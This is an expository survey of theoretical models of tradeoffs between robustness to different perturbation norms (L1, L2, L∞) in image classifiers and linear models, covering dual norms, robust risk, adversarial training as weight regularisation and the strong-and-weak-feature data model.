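# Theoretical models of tradeoffs between robustness to different kinds of perturbation

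## Perturbation sets, robust risk and what counts as a tradeoff

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers and returns a label. Small, carefully chosen changes to those numbers can make it return a wrong label, even when a person would hardly notice them. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Over the past decade, they have learned to train classifiers that withstand, within limits, the kind of change covered in training, but these classifiers can stay weak against other kinds or become weaker. Theorists have worked out when this must happen and how large the loss is, with much of the work about linear classifiers and Gaussian data.

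A network can resist small changes to every pixel and still fail when a few pixels change a lot. One network from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) correctly classifies 92.44% of unaltered test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy is 67.31% when an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, about 3%. *Sparse-PGD* (2024), which introduced one of the standard few-pixel attacks, reports that the network's accuracy falls to 5.9% when the attacker may change only 20 of the 1,024 pixels, but to any colour. Training can protect against such attacks, since a smaller network in the same paper, trained on exactly these changes, keeps 61.7% accuracy.

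### The size of a change

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes. Three norms measure its size:

- the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, ‖δ‖₁ = Σ|δᵢ|;
- the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδᵢ²);
- the L∞ ("L-infinity") norm is the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = max|δᵢ|.

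They can disagree badly about which of two changes is the larger.

| Change to the image | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number moves by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Twenty black pixels turn white | 60 | 7.75 | 1 |

The faint shift of the whole image and the single white pixel are almost the same size in L2, but the shift is 32 times larger than the pixel in L1 and 32 times smaller in L∞.

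Experiments on CIFAR-10 often limit the attacker to 8/255 in L∞, about 0.5 in L2 or 12 in L1. The faint shift in the first row just meets the L∞ limit but exceeds the L2 limit by a factor of 3.5 and the L1 limit by a factor of 8. Some protection carries over automatically, because no perturbation has an L∞ norm above its L2 norm, or an L2 norm above its L1 norm. A classifier that withstands every L∞ change up to 8/255 therefore also withstands every L1 or L2 change up to 8/255, but that is a sixteenth of the usual L2 limit and less than a three-hundredth of the usual L1 limit. The interesting pairs are those where neither set of allowed changes contains the other.

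For linear classifiers one more quantity does most of the work. Such a classifier computes a score w·x, a weighted sum of the inputs, and answers with its sign, so a perturbation δ moves the score by w·δ. The dual norm of w is the largest value that w·v can take over all v of norm at most 1:

‖w‖\* = max { w·v : ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }.

An attacker with budget ε can therefore move the score by at most ε‖w‖\*. Under an L∞ limit, the best attack moves every input by ε in the direction that worsens the score. This shifts the score by εΣ|wᵢ|, so the dual of L∞ is L1. Under an L1 limit, the best attack uses the whole budget on the input with the largest absolute weight. This shifts the score by ε max|wᵢ|, so the dual of L1 is L∞. L2 is its own dual. In general, Lp and Lq are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1.

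### Risk under one attack and under several

A perturbation set S is the collection of changes that a classifier is required to withstand; much of the literature says "threat model". It may be a norm ball, meaning all δ up to some size, but it may equally be all recolourings of 20 pixels or all rotations up to 30 degrees. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, supply the definitions that most later work follows. The robust risk of a classifier f is the probability, over a random example x with label y, that some allowed change makes f wrong:

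R(f; S) = Pr[ f(x + r) ≠ y for some r in S ].

Robust accuracy is one minus this. If S contains only the zero perturbation, robust risk is the ordinary error rate.

Experiments give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack that finds no harmful change does not prove that none exists. On 1,000 test images, the ensemble of attacks that had been the standard for few-pixel changes left Wang and colleagues' network with 5.2% accuracy. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduced a better search procedure, which left it with 3.1%. The same procedure reduced the few-pixel specialist's accuracy to 58.0% on a sample of 2,000 images.

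Adversarial training aims at robust risk directly. In place of the average loss on the training examples, it minimises the average of the worst loss over S,

min over θ of the mean of max { L(x + r, y; θ) : r in S },

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss. At each step an attack algorithm searches for the r that raises the loss most on the current examples, and the optimiser then adjusts θ to lower the loss on those perturbed inputs. The result depends on S twice over, through the set itself and through how well the attack searches it.

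Risks against several perturbation sets S₁, …, Sₙ can be combined in two natural ways. Union risk, R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ), is the error rate against an attacker who picks the worst kind of perturbation for each input. Average risk is the mean of the separate risks R(f; Sᵢ). If a classifier has a robust risk of 0.3 against each of two sets, its average risk is 0.3. Its union risk is 0.3 if both attacks succeed on the same inputs, and 0.6 if no input is vulnerable to both. Union risk is at least as large as average risk, so any lower bound on average risk also holds for union risk.

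Papers do not all measure union robustness the same way. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports union accuracy as defined above, the share of samples still correct under all of its L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union robustness" to mean the plain average of L∞ and L2 accuracy. The same model would score higher on the second measure unless the same images failed both attacks, so anyone comparing figures from different papers needs to check which measure each paper uses.

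### Common corruptions

Most images that models misclassify in practice have not been altered by an attacker. A common corruption is a change, such as noise, blur, fog or lower contrast, that does not depend on the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the two benchmarks that recur in this literature. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity each. CIFAR-10-C is the CIFAR-10 version.

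A network's score on ImageNet-C is the average of 15 ratios, one for each corruption. Each ratio is the network's total error over the five severities divided by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The benchmark's creators ask researchers not to train on its corruptions, so that it tests perturbations absent from training.

Corruption robustness averages over corruptions, while robust risk takes a maximum over a perturbation set. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so a classifier with low robust risk on a set containing all the corrupted versions of an image would also do well on the corruption benchmark. But norm balls of the usual sizes do not contain them all, because fog or a strong change of contrast moves many pixel values by much more than 8/255. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out more generally that natural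 shifts in the data need not satisfy the threat model behind a robustness guarantee.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Much of the theory rests on a small artificial data distribution from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, which Tramèr and Boneh restated in the notation used here. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has d + 1 features:

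- x₀ equals y with probability p₀ ≥ ½, and −y otherwise;
- x₁, …, x_d are independent draws from N(yη, 1), the normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a positive constant α.

So x₀ is a strong feature, right most of the time by itself, and each of the others is a weak one. If p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and α = 4, then η = 0.04, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.6% of the time. But the average of the weak features has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01. Its mean is therefore four standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is wrong about three times in 100,000. To be accurate on unaltered data, a classifier should pool the weak features and more or less ignore x₀.

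An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η = 0.08 can shift every weak feature by 0.08 against the label. This moves the centre of their average from 0.04y to −0.04y, so the data look as though they came from the other class, and this classifier is right only about three times in 100,000. A classifier that uses only the strong feature x₀ keeps its 95% accuracy, because x₀ is either +1 or −1 and a shift of 0.08 cannot change its sign.

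Tsipras and colleagues concluded from this that accuracy and robustness conflict. Any classifier with ordinary error e has robust accuracy of at most e·p₀/(1 − p₀) against this attacker. With p₀ = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. They also showed that the solution depends on the training method. For linear classifiers with a standard margin-based loss, when α is at least 4 and p₀ is at most 0.975, ordinary training produces a classifier with accuracy above 99% on clean data and below 1% under attack, while adversarial training produces one with accuracy p₀ on both.

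Their theorem concerns one perturbation set and the unperturbed data. Tramèr and Boneh use the same distribution to study two perturbation sets at once. They caution that the distribution is far simpler than real data and is not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that trained networks pick up superficial image statistics that share some properties with the distribution's weak features.

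### Four claims under one word

The word "tradeoff" can refer to at least four different claims about two perturbation sets, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. The sections below state which claim each result supports. An experiment by Tramèr and Boneh helps distinguish these claims. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against L∞ changes up to 4/255, against L1 changes up to 2000/255 (about 7.8), and against whichever of the two did more damage to each image. The figures are percentages of 1,000 test images classified correctly.

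| Trained against | No attack | L∞ attack | L1 attack | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The strongest claim of a tradeoff is that no classifier can be robust to both perturbation sets. Such a limit comes from the data and the two sets, so more examples or a better training method cannot remove it. With two classes, Tramèr and Boneh call two sets mutually exclusive perturbations if every classifier has an average risk of at least one half, the same as guessing. They prove that certain L∞ and L1 sets are mutually exclusive for the strong-and-weak-feature data. The tradeoff is less severe for the networks in the table, since one of them withstands both attacks on 61.1% of the images.

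One model may still do worse than two specialists, each trained against only one of the sets. The specialists reach 71.0% and 66.2%. A single model that matched both would have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%, which it would reach only if every image that withstood the L1 attack also withstood the L∞ attack. The joint model falls 5.1 points short of that. This maximum may be too high a standard because it assumes complete overlap, but average accuracy needs no such assumption and shows a similar gap, 64.1% against 68.6%. These comparisons do not identify the cause of the gap. It could be inherent in the data, or it could come from too small a training set, the network or the training procedure.

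A third claim is only that robustness to one set does not transfer to the other. The L∞ specialist has 16.4% accuracy under L1 attack, far below the L1 specialist's 66.2%, though the L1 specialist does much better under L∞ attack, at 53.4%. *Auto-ART* (2026) found the same weakness more widely. Across ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, worst-case accuracy over several norms averaged 23.5 points below L∞ accuracy, and L1 attacks did the most damage to the L∞-trained models whose results it broke down by norm. The network in the opening example is another case of robustness failing to transfer. None of this shows that the two goals conflict, only that training did not protect the models against perturbations it never covered.

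The last claim is that training for one set lowers robustness to the other below that of an ordinary model. Testing it requires comparison with an undefended network, and the L∞ specialist in the table has higher L1 robustness than that baseline, 16.4% against 0.0%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Tramèr and Boneh measured 12.1% accuracy under L1 attack for an L∞-trained network and 12.4% for an undefended one, a difference too small to count as harm. A gradient-based attack alone would have put the L∞-trained network at 66.9% because of gradient masking. The model's gradients had become uninformative, so attacks that follow them failed although adversarial examples existed.

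In the artificial data, adversarial training against L∞ changes clearly makes the classifier more vulnerable to L1 changes. An L1 change of size 2 can move the average of 10,000 weak features by at most 0.0002, so it has little effect on the ordinary classifier, which uses that average. The adversarially trained classifier uses only x₀, and the same L1 change, applied entirely to x₀, reverses its sign and reduces accuracy to zero.

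## Adversarial training of linear models as a penalty on the weights

In the artificial data, small L∞ changes defeat the classifier that pools the weak features, and L1 changes defeat the one that relies on the strong feature. A short calculation with the dual norm explains both failures and shows how adversarial training against any norm ball affects the weights of a linear model.

### What the worst perturbation costs

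Take a linear classifier that answers with the sign of w·x + b, where b is a constant offset. Its margin on an example x with label y = ±1 is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is correct. A perturbation δ changes the margin to

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ).

Only the last term depends on δ, and an attacker limited to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε wants to make it as negative as possible. Write δ = εv with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. By the definition of the dual norm, w·v is at most ‖w‖\*, and since −v has the same size as v, w·v is also at least −‖w‖\*. The last term therefore cannot fall below −ε‖w‖\*. Some v of size 1 attains the maximum in the definition, so the attacker can reach this limit:

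min { y(w·(x + δ) + b) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖\*.

The equality is exact, and every example loses the same amount. The best attack depends on the weights and the label but not on x. Under an L2 limit, it moves x by ε along w. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, trace the L∞ version, described earlier, to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy.

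A correctly classified example stays correctly classified under every perturbation of size up to ε if its margin is larger than ε‖w‖\*. Dividing the margin by ‖w‖\* therefore gives the example's distance to the decision boundary in the attacker's norm.

This explains both failures in the artificial data. The weights that average 10,000 weak features have an L1 norm of 1 but an L∞ norm of only 0.0001, so L∞ attacks reduce that classifier's margin far more than L1 attacks of the same size. For the classifier that uses x₀ alone, both norms are 1. Its margin of 1 is large enough to withstand the small L∞ attack but not an L1 attack of size 2.

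### One large weight or a hundred small ones

Two 100-dimensional weight vectors, (1, 0, …, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), show the effect without any data. Both have L2 norm 1.

| Attack | Norm of w that sets the cost | Margin lost by (1, 0, …, 0) | Margin lost by (0.1, …, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, size 0.1 | L1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |
| L1, size 1 | L∞ | 1 × 1 = 1.0 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |
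| L2, size 1 | L2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If a classifier with spread-out weights and one with sparse weights both have a margin of 0.5 on some example, the L∞ attack makes only the first misclassify it, and the L1 attack makes only the second misclassify it.

No choice of weights with L2 norm 1 makes both penalties small. Each wᵢ² is at most |wᵢ| times the largest absolute weight, and summing over i gives ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞. If ‖w‖₂ = 1 and the largest absolute weight is 0.1, the L1 norm must therefore be at least 10. The two vectors in the table are at opposite extremes of this tradeoff. In d dimensions the L1 norm can be up to √d times the L2 norm, and √d is 10 here and about 55 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image.

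This does not prove a tradeoff in accuracy, because the two classifiers may have different margins. Suppose that only the first input carries information, so that x = (y, 0, …, 0). The sparse classifier then has a margin of 1 and the spread-out one a margin of 0.1. The L1 attack reduces both margins to zero, so spreading the weights gains nothing, and the spread-out classifier does much worse under the L∞ attack. Whether robustness to one norm reduces robustness to the other therefore depends on both the norms and how the signal is distributed across the inputs.

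### A penalty inside the loss

For a linear classifier, adversarial training needs no search for the worst perturbation. If the loss ℓ falls as the margin grows, it is largest where the margin is smallest, so

max { ℓ(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } = ℓ( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖\* ).

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove a version that also covers regression. For any convex loss with a mild continuity condition, the worst perturbation moves the score up or down by the maximum possible amount, ε‖w‖\*.

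The usual way to keep weights small is to add a penalty to the training objective, as in mean ℓ(margin) + λ‖w‖. Adversarial training instead subtracts its penalty from the margin before computing the loss, so the penalty's effect depends on how well the model fits each example.

In logistic regression, the loss at margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the attack reduces the margin to m′ = m − ε‖w‖\*. If ‖w‖\* rises slightly while the original margins stay fixed, the loss on an example rises at the rate ε/(1 + e^(m′)). That rate is close to ε for an example the model gets badly wrong, ε/2 when m′ = 0, and only 0.0067ε when m′ = 5. An added penalty λ‖w‖ creates the same pressure to shrink the weights however well the model fits. Under adversarial training, that pressure is weak on examples the model classifies confidently even under attack and strong on examples it already fits poorly, so adversarial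 training can make underfitting worse.

Adversarial training and an added penalty also differ in how they limit the size of the weights. Suppose some w and b give every training example a positive margin under attack. Doubling w and b doubles all these margins and lowers every logistic loss, so adversarial training constrains only the direction of the weights and never stops them from growing. With an added penalty, further growth eventually raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss.

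For a linear classifier with an ordinary error rate of e, *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) shows that attacks of size ε raise the average logistic loss by at least (e/2)ε‖w‖\* and at most ε‖w‖\*. The lower bound comes from the misclassified examples, on which the loss rises at least half as fast as the margin falls. For a classifier with 10% error, the effective penalty is therefore between 0.05 and 1 times ε‖w‖\*.

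### When it equals an added penalty

For one kind of attacker the penalty moves outside the loss exactly. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin reaches 1. A support vector machine (SVM) minimises this loss plus a penalty on the norm of the weights. Their attacker has a single budget c to share among all n training examples, so that ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c. They proved that if no linear classifier separates the training data, minimising the worst total hinge loss is the same as minimising

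c‖w‖\* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

A perturbation δᵢ lowers one margin by at most ‖δᵢ‖‖w‖\*, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so the attacker can add at most c‖w‖\* to the total loss. The attacker can reach this bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, whose hinge loss is already positive and therefore rises by exactly as much as the margin falls. Such an example exists for every w because the data are not separable. On separable data, all the examples may have margins well above 1, in which case the attacker uses up part of the budget before causing any loss, and the penalty c‖w‖\* overstates the added loss.

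Standard adversarial training gives each example its own perturbation budget. If each of 1,000 examples may move by 0.1, the perturbations can add up to 100 and can all push the data in a coordinated direction. Xu and colleagues consider this overly conservative for noise-like disturbances, and cite earlier experiments in which norm-penalised classifiers often did better on such disturbances than classifiers trained with separate budgets. Separate budgets are the right model for an attacker who can alter every test input.

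Their equivalence also gives a reason to choose one penalty over another. An SVM's usual L2 penalty protects against L2 disturbances. If the expected disturbances are measured in a different norm, the matching penalty uses the dual of that norm.

### Sparse and even weights in spam and malware filters

In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to filters that an attacker tries to evade. A spammer who wants to change as few words as possible resembles an L1 attacker, and the matching penalty is the L∞ norm of the weights. This penalty depends only on the largest absolute weight, so the smaller weights can grow to that level without increasing it. Strong regularisation therefore tends to give all the weights the same small absolute value. Training against an L∞ attacker instead corresponds to an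 L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

They measured how even the weights are with

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞),

which runs from 1/d, when a single weight is nonzero, to 1, when all the weights have the same absolute value. The two vectors in the 100-dimensional example score 0.01 and 1.

Their experiments used a spam filter with 200 word features and a detector of malicious PDF files with 114 keyword counts. The results are averages over five runs, each with 500 training and 500 test samples. As the attacker changed more features, the SVM with an L∞ penalty lost performance more slowly than the standard SVM and the other variants. In another test, the attacker altered a handwritten 9 to make it pass for an 8. The L∞-penalised SVM did better against the L1 attack, and the standard SVM did better against the L2 attack. A single digit is weak evidence, and none of the experiments included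 an L∞ attack, so their support for pairing L∞ attacks with L1 penalties is only mathematical.

For the PDF detector, the dual norm stops being the right quantity because an attacker can easily add keywords to a file but cannot remove them without risking damage to it. Demontis and colleagues found that an SVM with a mixture of L1 and L∞ penalties resisted this attack better than the standard SVM, although its weights were less even.

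The reason is that a norm ball allows changes in both directions. For a general perturbation set S, the margin lost is the largest value of −y(w·δ) over δ in S, so an attacker who can choose from two sets causes the larger of the two losses in margin. If the attacker can only add keywords, with a total budget ε, the detector's margin falls by ε times the size of its most negative weight. Large positive weights don't add to this loss, but they still count toward the measure E.

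### Regression, lasso and ridge

In regression the model predicts a number, β·x, and errors in both directions count. Let r = y − β·x be the error on one example. A perturbation of size ε can move the prediction up or down by as much as ε‖β‖\*, and the worst one moves it further from y. The worst squared error is therefore (|r| + ε‖β‖\*)², and adversarial training minimises the mean of

(|y − β·x| + ε‖β‖\*)².

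Multiplying out the square shows how this acts on the weights:

mean r² + 2ε‖β‖\* · mean |r| + ε²‖β‖\*².

Two standard penalised methods are ridge regression, which adds λ‖β‖₂² to the mean squared error, and the lasso, which adds λ‖β‖₁ and sets many coefficients to zero. Adversarial training against L∞ attacks resembles the lasso because the dual norm of L∞ is L1, and training against L2 attacks resembles ridge regression. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. As ε and λ varied, the coefficients from L∞ training and the lasso followed very similar paths, and both methods gave sparse models. L2 training also behaved much like ridge regression, except when the regularisation was strong, because its coefficients all collapsed to zero at an ε of about 0.3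 while the ridge coefficients shrank gradually.

Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) showed when this resemblance becomes an equivalence. Suppose every y is positive, each input variable averages zero over the data, and the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its y. Then |r| = y − β·x on every example, and the mean of |r| equals the mean of y, whatever β is. The middle term above therefore becomes a constant times ‖β‖\*. Under these conditions, the solution of L∞ training is also a lasso solution for some λ, and a similar argument connects L2 training with ridge regression. They also showed that the solutions roughly agree more generally when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero.

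Outside these conditions, the middle term makes the penalty stronger on noisier data, because its weight is proportional to the average error. To guarantee a small prediction error, the lasso needs a λ proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which the user often does not know. For L∞ training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound of the same order when ε is proportional to √(log p / n), with p inputs and n examples, so the user can choose ε without knowing the noise level.

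### Exact fits below a threshold

With more inputs than examples, many coefficient vectors usually fit the training data exactly. Among them, the minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest ‖β‖\*. Ridge regression approaches the one with the smallest L2 norm as λ goes to zero, and the lasso has a similar relation to the one with the smallest L1 norm. Adversarial training gives the exact fit already at a positive ε. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, if the n rows of the data matrix X are linearly independent, the minimum-norm interpolator is a solution precisely when ε is no larger than

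1 / (n · max |αᵢ|),

where α is the vector that maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1.

A single example with x = 1 and y = 1 shows why the change is abrupt. The objective is (|1 − β| + ε|β|)². As β goes from 0 to 1, the error falls by 1 and the penalty rises by ε. The best choice is therefore β = 1, which fits the example exactly, if ε is below 1, and β = 0 if ε is above 1. Ridge regression on the same example gives β = 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.67 for λ = 0.5 and approaches 1 only as λ goes to 0. The difference comes from the absolute value |r|, whose kink at zero keeps the errors at exactly zero, much as the lasso's penalty keeps coefficients at zero. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 inputs, the training error dropped suddenly to zero at the threshold the formula gives.

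Below the threshold, adversarial training adds nothing beyond the minimum-norm fit, provided the norm matches the attack. Ribeiro and colleagues bound the extra error that an attack causes on new data. For an interpolator that matches the attack, the bound is proportional to the size of the attack divided by the threshold. In their experiments, this threshold grew relative to the size of the inputs as they added inputs, so larger models could become more robust. For the minimum-L2 interpolator under L∞ attack, however, the corresponding bound grows with √p, the same factor that separated the L1 and L2 norms of the spread-out vector. The paper cites earlier examples in which extra inputs made such a model more vulnerable.

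### Optimisers that choose a norm

In classification with separable data, the counterpart to the minimum-norm interpolator is the linear classifier that withstands the largest ε on every training example. Faghri and colleagues cite a result from robust optimisation showing that this classifier is the one with the smallest ‖w‖\* among those whose margins are all at least 1. They combined this result with a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about training without any attack or penalty.

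The theorem concerns steepest descent, which at each step moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length, measured in some norm. On separable data with an exponential loss and suitably small steps, the direction of w converges to one that maximises the smallest margin relative to the same norm of w. By duality, each choice of norm therefore leads to a classifier that is as robust as possible to one kind of attack.

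| Optimiser | Change to the weights at each step | Norm of w in the margin | Attack it resists best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | Only the weight with the largest gradient | L1 | L∞ |
| Gradient descent | All weights, in proportion to their gradients | L2 | L2 |
| Sign gradient descent | All weights, by the same amount | L∞ | L1 |

Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time and tends towards sparse solutions with few large weights, while sign gradient descent changes all the weights by equal amounts and tends towards spread-out solutions. Gradient descent maximises the L2 margin, which also determines a linear classifier's robustness to Gaussian noise. Linear models trained on the same data with different optimisers can therefore all reach perfect training accuracy and still be vulnerable to different attacks.

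On synthetic data with more inputs than examples, Faghri and colleagues found the predicted match between optimisers and attacks, and the gaps between the methods widened with more inputs per example. A vanishingly small penalty on the matching norm gave the same robustness as the matching optimiser. Adversarial training reached that level only with the largest ε that any linear classifier could withstand, and finding that ε normally requires training several models.

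The architecture can also determine which norm is kept small. A two-layer convolutional network without nonlinearities computes a linear function of its input, but training its layers by gradient descent tends to give weights whose Fourier coefficients, which describe the weights as a sum of waves, have a small L1 norm. The resulting classifier is as robust as possible to perturbations in which the size of every wave component is limited. All these guarantees concern the training examples, and guarantees for new data require further assumptions about the distribution.

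### Kernels and neural networks

Kernel methods fit a linear model to features φ(x) that can be nonlinear functions of the input. They use a kernel function k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) to avoid computing the features themselves. When the features are nonlinear, the exact formula for linear models no longer covers changes to the input. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker change the features directly. The worst squared error is then again (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector in feature space. They minimise it by solving a series of reweighted ridge regressions.

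Their objective is an upper bound on the loss under any input change that moves the features by at most ε. The kernel determines which input changes meet this condition. With the Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), a change δ moves the features by a squared distance of 2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖₂²), so the allowed changes form an L2 ball. The Laplacian kernel has the L1 norm in the exponent, so they form an L1 ball.

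The drawback is that an attacker in feature space can make changes that no change to the input could produce. Xu and colleagues had already related disturbances in feature space to disturbances of the input for SVMs. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) criticises training methods based on their bound as often over-conservative. It treats adversarial training of kernel classifiers against input perturbations as an open problem and proposes an approximation for small ε.

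For a neural network with score f(x), the dual-norm formula holds only as a first-order approximation. For a small perturbation δ, the score at x + δ is roughly f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ, where the gradient ∇f(x) is the score's rate of change with each input. The gradient takes the place of w, so the worst perturbation changes the score by about ε‖∇f(x)‖\*. This penalty varies between examples, and it can be badly wrong if the gradient changes within the perturbation set.

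Suppose the score near an input x is f(x + δ) = 1 − 100δ², where a positive score is correct. The gradient at δ = 0 is zero, so the first-order approximation predicts that a small attack won't change the score. But a change of 0.1 lowers it from 1 to 0. A small gradient at the training examples therefore doesn't prove that a model is robust, which is also why gradient masking can mislead an evaluation.

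Suggala and colleagues prove an upper bound that avoids this error by using the largest gradient norm anywhere in the perturbation set. In the example, the slope reaches 20 at the edge, so the bound on the lost score is 0.1 × 20 = 2, twice the score actually lost. Their theorem gives a matching lower bound for linear classifiers but not for nonlinear ones.

Experimental results on deep networks also differ from the linear theory. Faghri and colleagues tested TRADES, which adds a robustness penalty to the ordinary loss, on CIFAR-10. Robustness fell as they reduced the penalty's coefficient, whereas a linear model on separable data becomes most robust as the coefficient approaches zero. They suspect that larger networks and longer training would narrow the difference.

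## Why a feature can be robust to one perturbation and fragile to another

The dual norm measures how much an attack can reduce a linear classifier's margin, but a classifier can tolerate a larger loss on an input that predicts the label well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives definitions that account for both predictive value and vulnerability, and that also apply to nonlinear models.

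### Useful features and robust features

A feature, in their terms, is any function f from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With labels y = ±1 and a perturbation set S:

- f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if the mean of y·f(x) is at least ρ;
- f is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the mean of min { y·f(x + δ) : δ in S } is at least γ;
- f is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ well above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

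A feature's usefulness depends only on the data, but its robustness also depends on the perturbation set S, so "robust feature" has no definite meaning until S is specified.

For a linear feature f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x, the mean under attack has a simple form. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that an attack of size ε reduces it to

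mean of y·f(x) − ε‖a‖\*/s.

Changing the attacker's norm leaves the first term alone and changes only the second.

### What it costs to reverse each feature

In the strong-and-weak-feature data, an attacker who wants to turn x₀ from y into −y must change one number by 2, and such a change has size 2 in every norm. To make the weak features look like those of the other class, the attacker must shift all d of them by 2η. The size of that shift in the Lp norm is

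2η·d^(1/p) = 2α·d^(1/p − 1/2).

With d = 10,000 and α = 2, each weak feature moves by 0.04.

| Norm | Cost of reversing x₀ | Cost of shifting all the weak features |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2 | 0.04 |
| L2 | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | 2 | 400 |

Under L∞ the strong feature is 50 times harder to reverse than the weak ones, and under L1 it is 200 times easier. With these numbers, the strong feature becomes the easier one to reverse when p falls below about 2.35. Adding more weak features, with α fixed, widens the gap under both L∞ and L1, because the exponent 1/p − 1/2 is negative for p above 2 and positive for p below 2. The L2 size of the perturbation needed to reverse the weak features stays at 2α however many there are.

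Goh's formula gives the same reversal in terms of the definitions. If p₀ = 0.95, x₀ has a usefulness of 0.90 and the scaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.89. An L∞ attack of size 0.04 lowers the usefulness of x₀ to 0.86 and that of the average to −0.89. An L1 attack of size 2 lowers the usefulness of x₀ to −1.1 and leaves that of the average at 0.89. Each feature is robust to one attack and useful but non-robust under the other. Tramèr and Boneh start from this observation in their proof that no classifier, however it combines the features, can withstand both attacks.

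### Why accuracy conflicts with L∞ robustness in this data

The bound that Tsipras and colleagues proved for this data, a robust accuracy of at most e·p₀/(1 − p₀) for a classifier with ordinary error e, follows from a short argument about which examples look alike. Let u be the classifier's error rate on unaltered examples where x₀ is right, and v its error rate where x₀ is wrong. Then

e = p₀u + (1 − p₀)v.

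An L∞ attacker with budget 2η gives the weak features the distribution they have in class −y. If x₀ = y, the attacked example has the same distribution as an unaltered example of class −y on which x₀ is wrong, so the classifier outputs y with probability v. If x₀ = −y, it has the same distribution as an unaltered example of class −y on which x₀ is right, so the classifier outputs y with probability u. The classifier's accuracy under this attack is therefore p₀v + (1 − p₀)u, which is at most p₀/(1 − p₀) times e because p₀ is at least one half.

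If p₀ = 0.95, x₀ is wrong in only 5% of the unaltered examples. Even if all the errors of a classifier with 1% error fall on these examples, it gets 80% of them right by following the weak features instead of x₀. Under attack, x₀ and the weak features disagree in the same way in 95% of examples, but x₀ is now correct. The classifier is therefore right on at most 20% of these, or 19% of all examples.

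More data would not remove this vulnerability, since even the classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error has it. Tsipras and colleagues' results on images are consistent with this. With few training examples, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but with more examples the adversarially trained models were less accurate than standard ones.

Whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the perturbation set. An L1 attack of size 2 barely moves the average of the weak features, so with d = 10,000 and α = 4, the more accurate of the two simple classifiers is also more robust to L1 perturbations.

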